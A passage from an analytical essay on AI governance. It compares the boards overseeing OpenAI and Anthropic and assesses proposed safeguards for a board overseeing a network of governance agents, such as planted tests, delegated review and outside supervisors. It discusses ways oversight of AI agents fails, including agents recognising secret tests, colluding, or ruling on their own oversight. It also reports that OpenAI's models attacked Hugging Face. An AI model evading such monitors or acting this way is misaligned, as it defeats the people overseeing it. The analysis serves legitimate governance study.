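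The founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, which lets them elect the three directors the trust doesn't choose. If most of the founders cannot agree, the share's votes split in the same proportions as those of the ordinary voting shares. The share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders still at the company. Until then, the founders win any ordinary shareholder vote on which they agree, but they cannot elect a majority of the board.

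The trust's majority can also be smaller in practice than on paper. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), listed only three directors elected by the trust on 7 October 2026, because the trust's fourth seat was empty. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and an investors' representative. Under the company's certificate at the time, the chief executive broke ties, so Dario Amodei would have had the deciding vote if the board had split between the trust's appointees and the other directors.

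### Who can overrule the trust

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes several ways to change the trust. Trustees and stockholders could amend it together. Until the trust gained its majority on the board, trustees and directors could too. A large enough majority of stockholders could also change it without the trustees' consent, and the required majority would rise as Anthropic's technology became more powerful. The account calls this last route a "failsafe" for stockholders and says that Anthropic regards the trust as a "modest experiment".

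Anthropic kept the trust agreement private for years, so outsiders could not check the details. On 22 October 2026, a Wall Street Journal article, published in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), still described a trust that could fill the board and block major decisions under undisclosed rules. Four days later the company filed the agreement with its prospectus, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

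*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders receive a class of stock that votes only on certain matters and has no claim on profits. Public investors have at most 49.9% of the general vote, so they can't form a simple majority of it without the founders. The people best placed to use the failsafe and remove the trust's powers are now those whose work the trust oversees.

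The trustees' rights to information are narrower than their right to elect directors. Under the 2023 terms, they received advance notice of certain major corporate actions. Anthropic's 2025 safety policy also committed the company to share its reports on dangerous capabilities with the board and the trust before deploying a model that needed stronger safeguards. These rights give trustees time to object, but the company's staff write the reports. The annual public benefit report that Anthropic (2026) introduced usefully closes with commentary from the trustees, which gives them a place to disagree in public.

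According to the prospectus, the trustees have no authority over Anthropic's daily management or strategy (*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, Popular AI, 2026). They act mainly through the directors they choose. Even the directors' role is unclear in the most important case, the decision whether to release a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for the board to make that decision.

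### Too much power or too little

Anthropic defends the whole arrangement as a way to protect the mission from investors. According to KSL, the prospectus calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The trust then offers some protection against the founders, and becomes more important once they leave.

The law professor Jesse Fried and his co-author Idan Reiter object to giving mission guardians power over investors at all. Their example is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker that Unilever bought in 2000. Unilever accepted an independent board that had the power to protect the brand's social mission and chose its own successors. In 2021 the board decided not to renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several American states sold pension investments in Unilever. Unilever overrode the board in 2022 and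 gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls. Unilever later separated from its ice cream business.

Fried and Reiter argue that the guardians harmed investors and brought about the result they had tried to prevent. The second claim is persuasive, but the harm to investors is harder to measure. Gioino cites a fall of $20 billion to $26 billion in Unilever's market value over the following months, but other news surely affected the shares of such a large company. Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI, where Altman returned and the directors most concerned about safety left. That is a fair description of the outcome, although according to the later review, safety was not the reason for Altman's dismissal.

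In June 2026 Fried preferred Anthropic's design because investors could terminate the trust. He expected trustees to back off before investors used this "kill switch". The essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* treats the same provision as a reason to doubt that the trust can do anything. Trustees who back off whenever stockholders seriously object will cause them little trouble, but will also give little protection when safety and profit seriously conflict.

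Mowshowitz instead objects that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Its four members know a lot about health, security, economics and science, but none has made a career in AI safety. Frazier calls the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts" on their character, and notes that the founders helped select the first ones. Hurwicz's answer to the oversight regress similarly relied on finding a few people of unusual integrity.

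### How the boards compare

| | OpenAI's board in 2023 | OpenAI Foundation in late 2026 | Anthropic's trust in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Heard of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter | Relies largely on company staff | Advance notice of some actions, and reports by company staff |
| Time | Acted quickly, with little preparation | Part-time safety committee | Part-time trustees, with one place vacant |
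| Independence | Three outsiders among six directors | Two of 11 directors are not on the company's board | No financial stake, but one trustee left for an executive job |
| Legal power | Could dismiss the chief executive | Can replace every director and halt a release | Can replace four of seven directors |
| Making a decision hold | Reversed in four days | No comparable public test | No comparable public test |

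The OpenAI Foundation could stop a model immediately, but most of the people who would decide also direct the company that wants to sell it. Anthropic's trustees have no shares to protect, but they would have to work through the company's directors. If the directors refused, replacing them would take time, and the model could be released in the meantime.

Cuéllar's move shows that a trustee without shares can still go on to earn money from a job at the company, though it doesn't show that he went easy on Anthropic as a trustee. Barring trustees from such jobs for a few years after they leave would remove the temptation, but it would also put off some candidates.

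All three probably do worst on the test of whether they have enough time. Shah and Fontaine each run an organisation, and Stubbs is a working scientist. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, but in October its members were the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. People with such careers bring judgment and contacts, but they are also the kind of busy outside directors whom Fich and Shivdasani found to be weak monitors. Critics have raised a similar doubt about OpenAI's safety committee, and the *OpenAI Report Card* questions whether the Foundation has given it enough staff and money.

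### What the companies put in writing

Written safety frameworks could reduce this dependence on individuals by setting out who makes decisions and who checks them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve AI companies in December 2025 on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%.

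The gap between ordinary and best practice was widest in risk governance, which includes board oversight. The median company scored 20%, but a company that copied the best commitment on each point from its rivals would have scored 75%. Other companies had already written down the missing commitments, which suggests that the median score is due more to a lack of will than a lack of knowledge.

A risk officer or internal auditor can tell directors things that the chief executive would prefer them not to hear. In the governance results, the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, and only Anthropic described such a position in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. OpenAI's directors had to rely on two executives who changed sides, and most of the frameworks would leave a board in a similar position.

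Stelling and colleagues also found that the frameworks often left unclear who had the final decision or a veto, and used phrases such as "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development. Even a board with full legal power would struggle to enforce such a commitment. However, the scores measure only written commitments, so a company with vigilant directors and a vague document would look worse than it is.

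Frameworks can also change faster than boards do. Anthropic replaced the version its score was based on in February 2026, and dropped an earlier promise to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. The *OpenAI Report Card* says that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team shortly before the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's framework still carries the team's name. A board that judges management by a framework therefore has to watch for changes to it as well as breaches.

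### When the company can leave its board

The OpenAI staff letter accused the directors of saying that the company's destruction "would be consistent with the mission". This could have been true if the work had ended with the company, but Altman and his colleagues could have continued it at Microsoft. The directors had to choose between Altman at OpenAI under a weaker board and Altman at Microsoft, which had no nonprofit above it. Refusing to reinstate him may well have become the worse option for their own mission.

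A simple calculation shows how the threat of departure limits a board. Suppose that stopping some dangerous work would prevent harm H. If a share q of the work moves elsewhere, the board prevents only (1 − q)H. The work that moves also escapes oversight and causes extra harm qL, where L is the extra harm if all of it moved. Standing firm is worthwhile only if

(1 − q)H > qL

If H and L are equal, the board should stand firm only when it expects less than half of the work to move. If it expects 95% to move, it should stand firm only when H is more than 19 times L. Legal power doesn't appear in the inequality, because it determines only whether the board may give the order.

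Directors also have to estimate q. Business Insider later reported that many OpenAI employees had not wanted to work for Microsoft, so fewer might have left than signed the letter. The board had a few days to judge this, while almost every employee and investor was telling it the same thing.

If Mowshowitz is right about the override, Anthropic's staff could resist a decision by voting as well as by leaving. Rijo found a provision that takes away employees' voting stock if they join a competitor. This makes leaving slightly less attractive, but the penalty is small for someone a rival is eager to hire.

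Investors and suppliers can apply pressure without votes. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, mostly or entirely in shares that carry no general vote. But Zinner describes contracts that determine when suppliers must provide money and what happens if Anthropic doesn't pay its rent. Broadcom, for example, has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes instead of chip rent, at 9% interest, or 13% for notes issued during a breach. Some of Google's funding can depend on revenue targets. If the board held back a major model, Anthropic's revenue would fall and most of these obligations would remain.

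With the proceeds from its listing, Anthropic could survive a costly delay in the short term. Zinner puts the net proceeds at about $117 billion and the commitments due in the year after September 2026 at $70.7 billion. A long halt would be harder to survive because Anthropic's total commitments are around $900 billion. Zinner also cautions that the suppliers' rights are not evidence that any supplier has used them to influence Anthropic.

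The governance agents in a system like NetX can't resign and join Microsoft, so a board above them has less to fear from a staff revolt. But the companies that use the network can still leave, and developers may be able to copy its software. Ethereum's users split in 2016 over whether to reverse a large theft. Most moved to a version of the ledger that undid it, and a minority kept the original running as Ethereum Classic. If NetX's board made an unpopular ruling, participants could likewise move to a copy of the network where the ruling had no effect.

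Deposits and reputations that participants can't take with them would make this harder, which would help the board's rulings to hold.

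## What the proposed safeguards would fix and what they would cost

Protections against a board's bad rulings matter more when participants can't easily leave. Ruan proposes four: a minority of outside members, delegation of routine amendments to committees of governance agents, recusal from decisions that affect the Foundation's finances, and a gradual move to elected seats. The current specification contains none of them. Ruan describes them as requirements for a later transition away from Foundation control, so the board could operate without them while that control is strongest.

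### A minority that can ask but not decide

Ruan would add independent board members with no financial interest in the Foundation, drawn from universities, regulators or companies that use the network. On a board of nine with three outsiders, the six insiders win every vote on which they agree, but if two of them side with the outsiders, those five form a majority. The outsiders therefore matter most when the insiders disagree.

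The rest of the time, their influence depends on what they can find out and publish. In Sweden, a council of senior judges gives a public opinion on whether a bill is legally sound before parliament votes. The judges can't stop the bill, but as Rosenbacke and colleagues point out, a government that ignores them has to do so publicly. An outside member of NetX's board could have a similar effect if the charter let her publish a dissent along with her evidence. Ruan doesn't mention such a right or say who would choose the outsiders.

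Ruan also expects outsiders to narrow the information gap. This is doubtful, because they would initially know less than the Foundation's scientists, and Duchin and colleagues found that adding outsiders was associated with worse results at companies that were hard to understand. Outsiders do know some things that the Foundation doesn't. A member from a company that uses the network might notice that a small change to settlement times would disrupt her company's payroll. But she would also want low fees and lenient penalties, even if she owned no tokens.

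A stronger version would let any two outsiders bring a delegated matter before the full board or postpone a vote for two weeks. The insiders would keep their majority but find it harder to pass something nobody had read. The charter would have to limit the number of postponements, or two outsiders could delay votes indefinitely.

### Sending routine decisions down

Under tiered delegation, committees of governance agents would decide routine amendments, and the board would keep a veto only over changes that affect the core safety rules. If 30 of the 1,500 monthly matters in the 3,000-agent network affected those rules, a board working 40 hours a month could spend 80 minutes on each instead of 1.6.

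No director would see the other 1,470, so whoever sorts the matters would decide how far the board's authority extends in practice. Ruan doesn't say who would do the sorting, but the governance agent that writes the board's impact assessments is an obvious candidate. If 1% of the 1,470 are serious changes that were misfiled, about 15 a month would take effect without the board's review.

The board could check a random sample of the delegated matters. This table assumes that 15 of them are misfiled and that the checker recognises every misfiled matter she reads.

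| Delegated matters checked | Chance of finding at least one misfiled | Average number found |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 27% | 0.3 |
| 60 | 47% | 0.6 |
| 150 | 80% | 1.5 |
| 300 | 97% | 3.1 |

If she recognised only half of them, a sample of 30 would have about a 14% chance of turning one up.

Even a sample of 300 misses about 12 of the 15, so sampling can reveal that the sorter makes mistakes but is a poor way to stop them. If the board checked 30 matters a month, it would have about a 98% chance of finding at least one misfiled matter within a year, but around 180 serious changes would have taken effect by then. A board with staff could check larger samples. At ten minutes each, 300 checks would take 50 hours a month, which is more than the board's entire sitting time but only about a third of one employee's working hours.

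Checking amendments one at a time would also miss a gradual change. Suppose an agent may release up to €10,000 without a second approval, and a committee raises the limit by 20% on five occasions. Each increase looks routine, but together they raise the limit to about €24,900. Ruan expects the automatic check against the core safety rules to prevent this. That works if the rules set a maximum, but if they only require the limit to be proportionate, all five increases may pass. To guard against this, the board could review the total change in each important number every few months.

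NetX could also sort amendments less crudely by sending the board unfamiliar ones as well as obviously serious ones. *The Alignment Flywheel* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) describes a design in which AI agents look for safety failures and prepare fixes, while people can set the norms, thresholds and escalation rules, and approve releases. The software tracks how thoroughly anyone has checked similar cases. If that coverage is too thin, it sends the case to verification even when the safety score looks fine. Malomgré and Simoens have run the software in two demonstration scenarios, which isn't yet evidence about how well people would supervise it.

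Amendments that change what governance agents may do or who audits them are the hardest to delegate, because a committee of governance agents would be deciding on its own oversight. The charter could reserve all such amendments for the board, however routine they look, but delegation would then save less time.

### Recusal when everyone has the same interest

Ruan's recusal rule would require directors who are Foundation staff to abstain from decisions that directly affect the Foundation's economic position. If every director were on the staff, nobody could vote. If the board had three outsiders, they could decide, but only if its quorum is three or fewer.

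When a board lacks a quorum, the existing rule stays in place, which favors whoever benefits from that rule. If customers asked for a cut in a high network fee, the Foundation could keep the revenue because its directors had properly withdrawn from the vote. Courts avoid this kind of deadlock through a "rule of necessity". In *United States v. Will* (1980), the US Supreme Court ruled on a dispute about federal judges' pay because every judge who could have heard it had the same interest. NetX's directors could use that argument to vote on the Foundation's revenue, so the charter should name a substitute decision-maker in advance, such as a panel drawn from participants.

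The word "directly" also leaves a large gap, because it covers a fee change but perhaps not the exclusion of a competitor. If the directors decide which cases count, they will be judging their own conflicts of interest. A broad definition would solve this by moving many more decisions to the three outsiders, but they probably understand the system least, and the Foundation would have a strong reason to influence who they are.

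### Elections in which a few voters hold most of the votes

Under Ruan's last safeguard, the charter would set a timeline for replacing Foundation directors with elected ones "as the ecosystem demonstrates stable self-governance". Ruan doesn't define this condition or say who would certify it. Certification by the board would let directors choose when they leave, while certification by governance agents would let the agents choose when their overseers change. A fixed date would avoid both problems but might arrive while a few people still controlled most of the votes.

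Ruan would reduce the Foundation's share of seats as the numbers of governance agents and stakeholders grow, but neither number shows who controls the votes. Token holders often let a delegate vote for them. Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues (2026), in *Systematizing DAO Governance*, measured delegated votes in 52 decentralised autonomous organisations, mostly using data from October 2026. The largest delegate held a median of about 42% of these votes, and the ten largest together held about 98%. The largest delegate could meet the quorum alone in roughly two-thirds of the 38 organisations where the researchers could test this.

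A delegate with 42% of the delegated votes has a majority whenever voters cast fewer than 84% of those votes. If voters filled the seats one at a time by majority, that delegate could choose all nine directors. Proportional voting would limit the same delegate to about four seats. Madhwal and colleagues caution that concentration doesn't prove anyone has taken control, and holders can usually move their votes to someone else. Their sample also leaves out organisations that vote only off the blockchain.

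Other research finds similar concentration of voting power. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) reports that one delegate controls half the delegated votes in ENS, which runs a naming system for blockchain addresses. The 13 largest delegates together control more than half in Compound, a lending network, as do the 16 largest in Uniswap, a token exchange. According to *Slaying the Dragon* (2025), voters who each hold more than 5% of the votes on a proposal control 76.2% of the voting power in decisions.

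The sponsor may be one of the large holders. In *Who to regulate?*, Born, Gati and colleagues at the European Central Bank traced token holders in four financial networks using data from 2022 and 2023. The 100 largest holders owned more than 80% of the tokens in each network, and around half or more of the holdings belonged to addresses linked to the networks or to exchanges. The NetX Foundation could therefore give up its seats and win them back with its own tokens. Barring those tokens from elections would work only if officials could identify them, and Born and colleagues could not identify about a third of the top voters. NetX plans to link every agent to a responsible human, which would help if the records are accurate.

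NetX's practice of giving votes to people who stake (lock up) tokens could further concentrate voting power. Pahari (2026), in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, finds that staking and delegation help concentrate voting power, although designers introduced them to improve security or participation. Ruan also envisions a governance agent that votes on behalf of passive token holders. Because it would be a convenient default, it could easily become the largest delegate, and an agent would then be electing the board meant to oversee such agents. Another governance agent would police the election for vote-buying.

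For some other decisions, Ruan proposes quadratic voting, which gives each account votes equal to the square root of its tokens. Somebody with 10,000 tokens in one account gets 100 votes instead of 10,000. But if she splits the tokens evenly among 100 accounts, each account gets 10 votes, for a total of 1,000. The rule therefore relies on a registry that identifies accounts belonging to the same person, and in NetX a governance agent would run that registry.

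### Terms, staff and money

Ruan's list of safeguards leaves out fixed terms. A term that the Foundation can't cut short would protect a director who votes against it, and a ban on reappointment would remove her reason to please whoever decides on a second term. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose part of this for a small body that would judge AI companies' governance. Its members would serve three-year terms, and only a majority of the other members could remove one.

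When directors serve fixed terms, the board loses knowledge each time one leaves. If a new director needs a year to understand the system, a third of a board with staggered three-year terms is always still learning. Six-year terms reduce that share to a sixth, but a director who has grown too close to the Foundation then stays twice as long.

Accounting offers some evidence that rotation helps. *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (2014), a study of auditors in China by Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang, found more corrections to companies' accounts in a partner's last year before compulsory rotation and in the successor's first year. Partners seem to take more care when they know someone else will soon read the file, and their successors seem to notice different things. But a new audit partner can learn from trained colleagues who already know the client,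 while a new director might have only the governance agents to learn from.

That is one reason for the board to have its own technical staff. At NASA, a team with its own managers, budget and technical judgement checks software that could endanger astronauts. Rosenbacke and colleagues contrast this with the Boeing 737 MAX, where the regulator let the manufacturer check much of its own aircraft before two crashes killed 346 people.

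Staff would cost little compared with the rest of the system. Ruan's target is for the governance agents to consume no more than 12% of transaction value once the whole network is running. That allows up to €120 million on €1 billion of transactions, while twenty analysts at €200,000 each would cost €4 million. The charter should guarantee the money so that the Foundation can't cut it after an unwelcome ruling. A fixed sum would be safer than a share of network fees, because a share would give the analysts a reason to favour higher fees.

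The best evidence for changing who pays comes from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe testing a reform on a random group of these factories. The reform assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some measurements. Auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and the factories cut their emissions. Because the reform changed several things together, the experiment doesn't show how much the central fund contributed. Inspectors could also check an auditor's reading by measuring the pollution again, but there is often no comparable way to check whether an amendment is fair.

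Staff can capture a board too. If the directors can't follow their analysts' work, real authority passes from the governance agents to the analysts. This is still an improvement if the analysts are loyal to the board and the agents aren't, but the directors would have to judge that loyalty.

### A second AI supplier

The board's staff could use AI assistants from a company that supplies none of the governance agents. A different model is less likely to share the agents' blind spots, and the board could instruct it to look for harm instead of writing another balanced assessment. The model could also read far more than twenty analysts could.

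Systems from different suppliers can still make the same mistakes, because companies train models on similar data. The board could measure the overlap by giving both systems 100 amendments it knows are harmful. If each system misses 20 and their mistakes are independent, they should have about four misses in common. If they have 15 in common, the second system adds little protection.

This arrangement also gives the supplier influence and access to confidential records. If the assistant decides which of 1,500 matters the analysts read, the supplier's training choices shape the board's agenda. The case for separately supplied assistants rests mainly on the reasoning about independent errors, because direct evidence that they improve a board's decisions is lacking.

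### Waiting before a change takes effect

Many blockchain organisations hold approved decisions in a public queue before software carries them out. Madhwal and colleagues note that this delay protects people only if somebody can spot a problem in time and somebody has the power to cancel the decision.

In July 2024, Compound's voters narrowly approved moving about $24 million of its tokens into a vault run by a group around one large holder. Opponents negotiated a deal during the two-day wait before the transfer, and the group cancelled it. The case attracted attention because of the money involved. A change to an auditing rule might sit in the queue unread, so NetX would need to notify the companies affected by the change, which have the best reason to read it.

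A waiting period is worthwhile if it prevents more harm than the delay causes. Suppose 1% of amendments are harmful, each harmful one would cost €10 million, and reviewers would catch half of the harmful ones during the wait. The wait would then save an average of 0.01 × 0.5 × €10 million, or €50,000, per amendment, so it would be worthwhile if postponing an amendment cost less than €50,000 on average.

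It would do far more harm when an amendment is meant to stop a fraud already under way. Protective changes could take effect at once and lapse after 30 days unless the board confirmed them. But someone would have to decide which changes count as protective, and a rule that suspends a competitor's agents can look protective.

### Secret tests and the lazy reviewer

Planted test cases can measure how good a reviewer is. They can also give the reviewer a reason to look, as the economist David Rahman showed in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012).

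Rahman (2010), a draft of that paper, begins with Ann, who owns a restaurant and pays Bob to check each night that the cash in the till matches the bills. Ann is too busy to check his work. If she pays a bonus for reporting a mismatch, Bob can report one without counting. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to count. So Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he doesn't. Bob can't know which answer will earn his wage unless he counts.

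The same scheme could work for an agent that reviews amendments. Suppose a careful review takes the agent 1 unit of effort and the board plants harmful amendments 2% of the time. Under Rahman's formula, the board pays 1/0.02 = 50 units for flagging a planted amendment and 1/0.98, or about 1.02, for clearing an ordinary one.

| What the reviewer does | Average pay | Pay minus effort |
|---|---|---|
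| Clears everything unread | 0.98 × 1.02 = 1 | 1 |
| Flags everything unread | 0.02 × 50 = 1 | 1 |
| Reads carefully and reports honestly | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 |

These payments make careful reading and laziness equally attractive to a reviewer, and slightly larger payments would make careful reading the better choice. The board already knows the answer to its own test, so it doesn't need a second reviewer to check the first. This partly avoids the oversight regress, although somebody still has to make sure the board sets the tests honestly.

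The rewards become impractically large if tests are rare. If only one amendment in 1,000 is a plant, the payment for catching it rises to 1,000 units. Rahman acknowledges that collusion can defeat the scheme, since Ann's plan fails if someone tells Bob when she has taken the money. Governance agents built on the same model might recognise a test without anyone telling them. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, concludes that a chain of guards with no ethical motives can't monitor effectively if neighbours can strike corrupt bargains and rewards and punishments are capped. Penalties in NetX are capped if an agent can lose no more than its deposit. The result doesn't apply if some of the guards are honest, as Hurwicz hoped some would be.

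Ann's scheme needs another change before a board could use it. If Bob reports a mismatch on a night when Ann has taken nothing, he loses his wage, even if a waiter has stolen from the till. This problem doesn't arise in Rahman's solution, because workers there misbehave only when the owner secretly asks them to. Some real amendments will be harmful, so the board would have to investigate flags on amendments it didn't plant and reward the flags that prove correct. It would also need a reliable way to withdraw a planted amendment that passes review, and a waiting period would give it time to do so.

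Rahman lists many real uses of secret tests. Investigators have smuggled nuclear materials across the US border to test the guards, and police departments have dropped wallets near officers to see whether they turn in the money. These examples show that tests can reveal failures, but not that they prevent them. In 2015, undercover testers from the Department of Homeland Security got banned items past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, even though the screeners' agency had used covert tests for more than a decade.

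There is better evidence that people miss things they rarely see. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for a tool in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when 1% did. Planted cases might therefore keep human reviewers alert by making harmful amendments less rare. But 2% is still rare, so people might need more tests than software does, and every test takes time the board is short of.

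### Putting the power to stop outside

*Who Can Say No?*, an October 2026 proposal by Rosenbacke and colleagues, concerns companies that build advanced AI, but much of it could apply to NetX. It would give each consequential decision a named owner. Before anyone acted, a record would state who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision, who made it and whether anyone could still reverse it. An outside supervisor would read the whole record, and the public would get a summary. Challengers' names would stay confidential, but the summary would name anyone who overrode a warning. Every AI agent would also have a named owner, a stated purpose and an expiry date.

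For NetX, this would stop nine directors from using a joint vote to avoid individual responsibility. But it could make them too cautious. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this risk to a surgeon keeping his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients. A director might similarly reject any amendment that could embarrass her. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore judge owners on whether they disclosed the evidence and answered the warnings, not on the outcome. They concede that this would only reduce the problem.

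The proposal would also place a supervisory team inside each company, with the same access as employees. A fund supported by all participating companies would pay the team. Its leader would not report to the chief executive and could halt any action on a short, published list, such as releasing a model above a set level of capability or letting agents operate outside a test environment. In NetX, the list might include retiring an auditing agent or paying treasury money to the Foundation. One outsider who can halt such actions could protect participants better than three directors who lose every vote.

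Pooled funding is harder to arrange when there is only one sponsor. The companies that use NetX could contribute, but they share an interest in light penalties. A supervisor may also hesitate to use the power. Switzerland's financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023. For this reason, Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to disclose whether anyone has used or tested their power to stop.

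Finally, each company would publish how long it took to build a new system and how long an independent team took to complete a review specified in advance. It would also commit beforehand to what the team must finish before the next step. The two times show whether unanswered questions are piling up, but they don't measure safety, since a long review can be a poor one. Suppose NetX's staff could properly check 25 of the 30 serious amendments that arrive each month. The backlog would reach 60 within a year unless the company's commitment made new amendments wait. Making them wait protects the checkers' time but slows the system down, so everyone who wants a faster system has a reason to shorten the required review.

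Companies could publish their records and times without anyone's permission. The outside power to stop would need a contract and, eventually, a law. Rosenbacke and colleagues illustrate their ideas with fifty older institutions, from football referees to bank capital rules, and say that these don't prove the measures would work for AI. Three of the four authors work on tools for this kind of decision review. The Gujarat experiment gives their funding proposal some independent support, but no comparable test supports their proposal to publish times.

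Most of these safeguards ease one of the board's failures at the risk of aggravating another:

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Failure it can worsen |
|---|---|---|
| Outside minority | Conflict of interest | Capture, as newcomers rely more on reports |
| Tiered delegation | Too little attention | Capture, as agents decide most amendments and perhaps which ones the board sees |
| Recusal | Conflict of interest | Too little attention, as few or no directors remain to decide |
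| Elected seats | Conflict of interest | The same conflict, if the Foundation or another large holder controls the votes |
| Fixed terms and rotation | Conflict of interest | Capture, as experienced directors leave |
| Own budget and staff | Capture and too little attention | Capture by the staff |
| AI from a separate supplier | Capture and too little attention | Conflict of interest, if the supplier has a stake in the outcome |
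| Delays | Too little attention | None directly, but urgent fixes arrive later |
| Planted tests | Capture | Too little attention, as someone must write, track and withdraw them |
| Named decision owners | Conflict of interest | Too little attention, as records take time |
| Separately funded supervisor | Conflict of interest | Capture, as the supervisor depends on those it supervises for information |
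| Published times to build and check | Too little attention | Capture, if pressure to keep up makes reviews shallow |

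## Who can hold the board itself to account

Every safeguard inside NetX can fail if the directors ignore it, so someone outside has to be able to make them comply. Ruan leaves this to regulators and civil society, as existing systems of government do. But those systems have had centuries to settle which outsiders may demand documents, who may sue and what a court may order.

Ruan's research plan calls for later work on formal limits to the board's authority and rules on which outsiders the board answers to. Outside oversight would consist of duties to publish information, procedures for civil society groups to challenge decisions, and review rights for regulators. The plan leaves open whether these would solve the problem that every overseer needs another overseer. Ruan doesn't say who could bring a challenge, which records they would receive or what would happen if they won. The network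 could also open without any of this, because the list of what a single company needs before using the system safely includes eight governance agents but no outside reviewer.

Ruan also wants a formal proof that the chain of audits ends, but such a proof wouldn't give a regulator the staff or legal power to act. Ruan's method for detecting capture would help more. It compares how a governance agent enforces rules with how its mandate says it should. Outsiders could judge the board the same way if it had a written mandate with clear limits, but Ruan has yet to draft one.

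Ruan's plan would weaken outside control when regulators in different countries make incompatible demands. It sends the conflict to the Judicial DAO, a jury-like body inside the network, and may let the companies involved choose which country's rules to follow. Regulators are unlikely to let a network they regulate rule on their authority.

### Who may act, and what they can order

| Who may act | What prompts them | What they can find out | What they can obtain |
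|---|---|---|---|
| A US state attorney general | A charity misuses its assets, abandons its purpose or plans a major restructuring | Documents and testimony, by compulsion | A court order to block a deal, recover money or remove directors |
| Shareholders of a public benefit corporation | Directors seem to ignore the stated public purpose | Some company records, and more once a lawsuit is under way | A court order against the directors |
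| The enforcer of a purpose trust | Trustees neglect the trust's purpose | Whatever the trust document or a court allows | A court order against the trustees |
| The European Commission, for general-purpose AI models | A suspected breach or a serious risk | Documents, and access to the model for testing | Changes to the model, its withdrawal, or a fine |
| Journalists and staff | Anything they think is wrong | What they see or what sources tell them | Nothing directly, but they can alert all the others |

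Shareholders can sue to enforce a Delaware public benefit corporation's duty to balance profit against its purpose, but only if they own 2% of its shares, or $2 million of shares in a listed company if that is less. Investors with that much at stake usually want the share price to rise, so they often have little reason to sue in defence of the purpose. They would also have weak legal grounds, because the board may choose profit over purpose, as Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI must remain accountable to the public and its charitable purpose* points out. Lévesque, who compared the structures of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, concludes that all three companies resolve such tensions in favour of financial interest. Members of a nonprofit can sometimes sue too, but a nonprofit may have no members apart from its directors, and Ruan doesn't make NetX's participants members of the Foundation.

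A purpose trust pursues a goal instead of benefiting particular people, so it may have no beneficiary who could complain. The law therefore lets its founder name an enforcer. Under a special Cayman Islands regime, only the enforcer can sue, even if the trust has beneficiaries. Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust, and according to the 2023 account on the Harvard forum, the company and long-standing stockholders with a large enough stake can enforce it. They may well sue trustees who exceed their powers, but they have less reason to sue those who are too lenient with the company. NetX's charter could name a better enforcer, such as a consumer organisation, provided the Foundation couldn't dismiss it.

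Journalists and staff can't order a board to do anything, but the other outsiders often depend on them for information. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models had attacked Hugging Face, and realised it only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Automated governance loses some of this protection because it has fewer staff who might call a reporter. NetX, for example, would give most of the work of compliance clerks to agents.

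### California's agreement with OpenAI

The fullest example of outside supervision of an AI company's board is the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed with OpenAI on 27 October 2025. California's attorney general supervises charities that do business or hold assets in the state, even if they are incorporated elsewhere. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation with its headquarters in California, so it gave the attorney general notice of its restructuring. The attorney general agreed not to object in return for a list of commitments. Delaware issued a parallel statement, which its Department of Justice announced in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

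Civil society groups had asked for more in the *Petition to Attorney General re OpenAI* (2025), which urged California that April to sue and to move OpenAI's charitable assets to a separate nonprofit with an independent board. The petitioners could not compel either step. After the deal, Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called the result contrary to the charitable mission but much better than OpenAI's first proposal.

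In September 2026 the coalition judged OpenAI's record on 20 commitments. These are the main ones:

| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | Critics' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Safety decisions | The company's directors consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits | Potentially noncompliant |
| Safety committee | It belongs to the nonprofit and has a contractual right to approve the company's safety-related actions | Presumed compliant |
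| Halting releases | The committee can require safeguards or stop a release | Compliant |
| Resources | The company gives the nonprofit the staff and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge | Potentially noncompliant |
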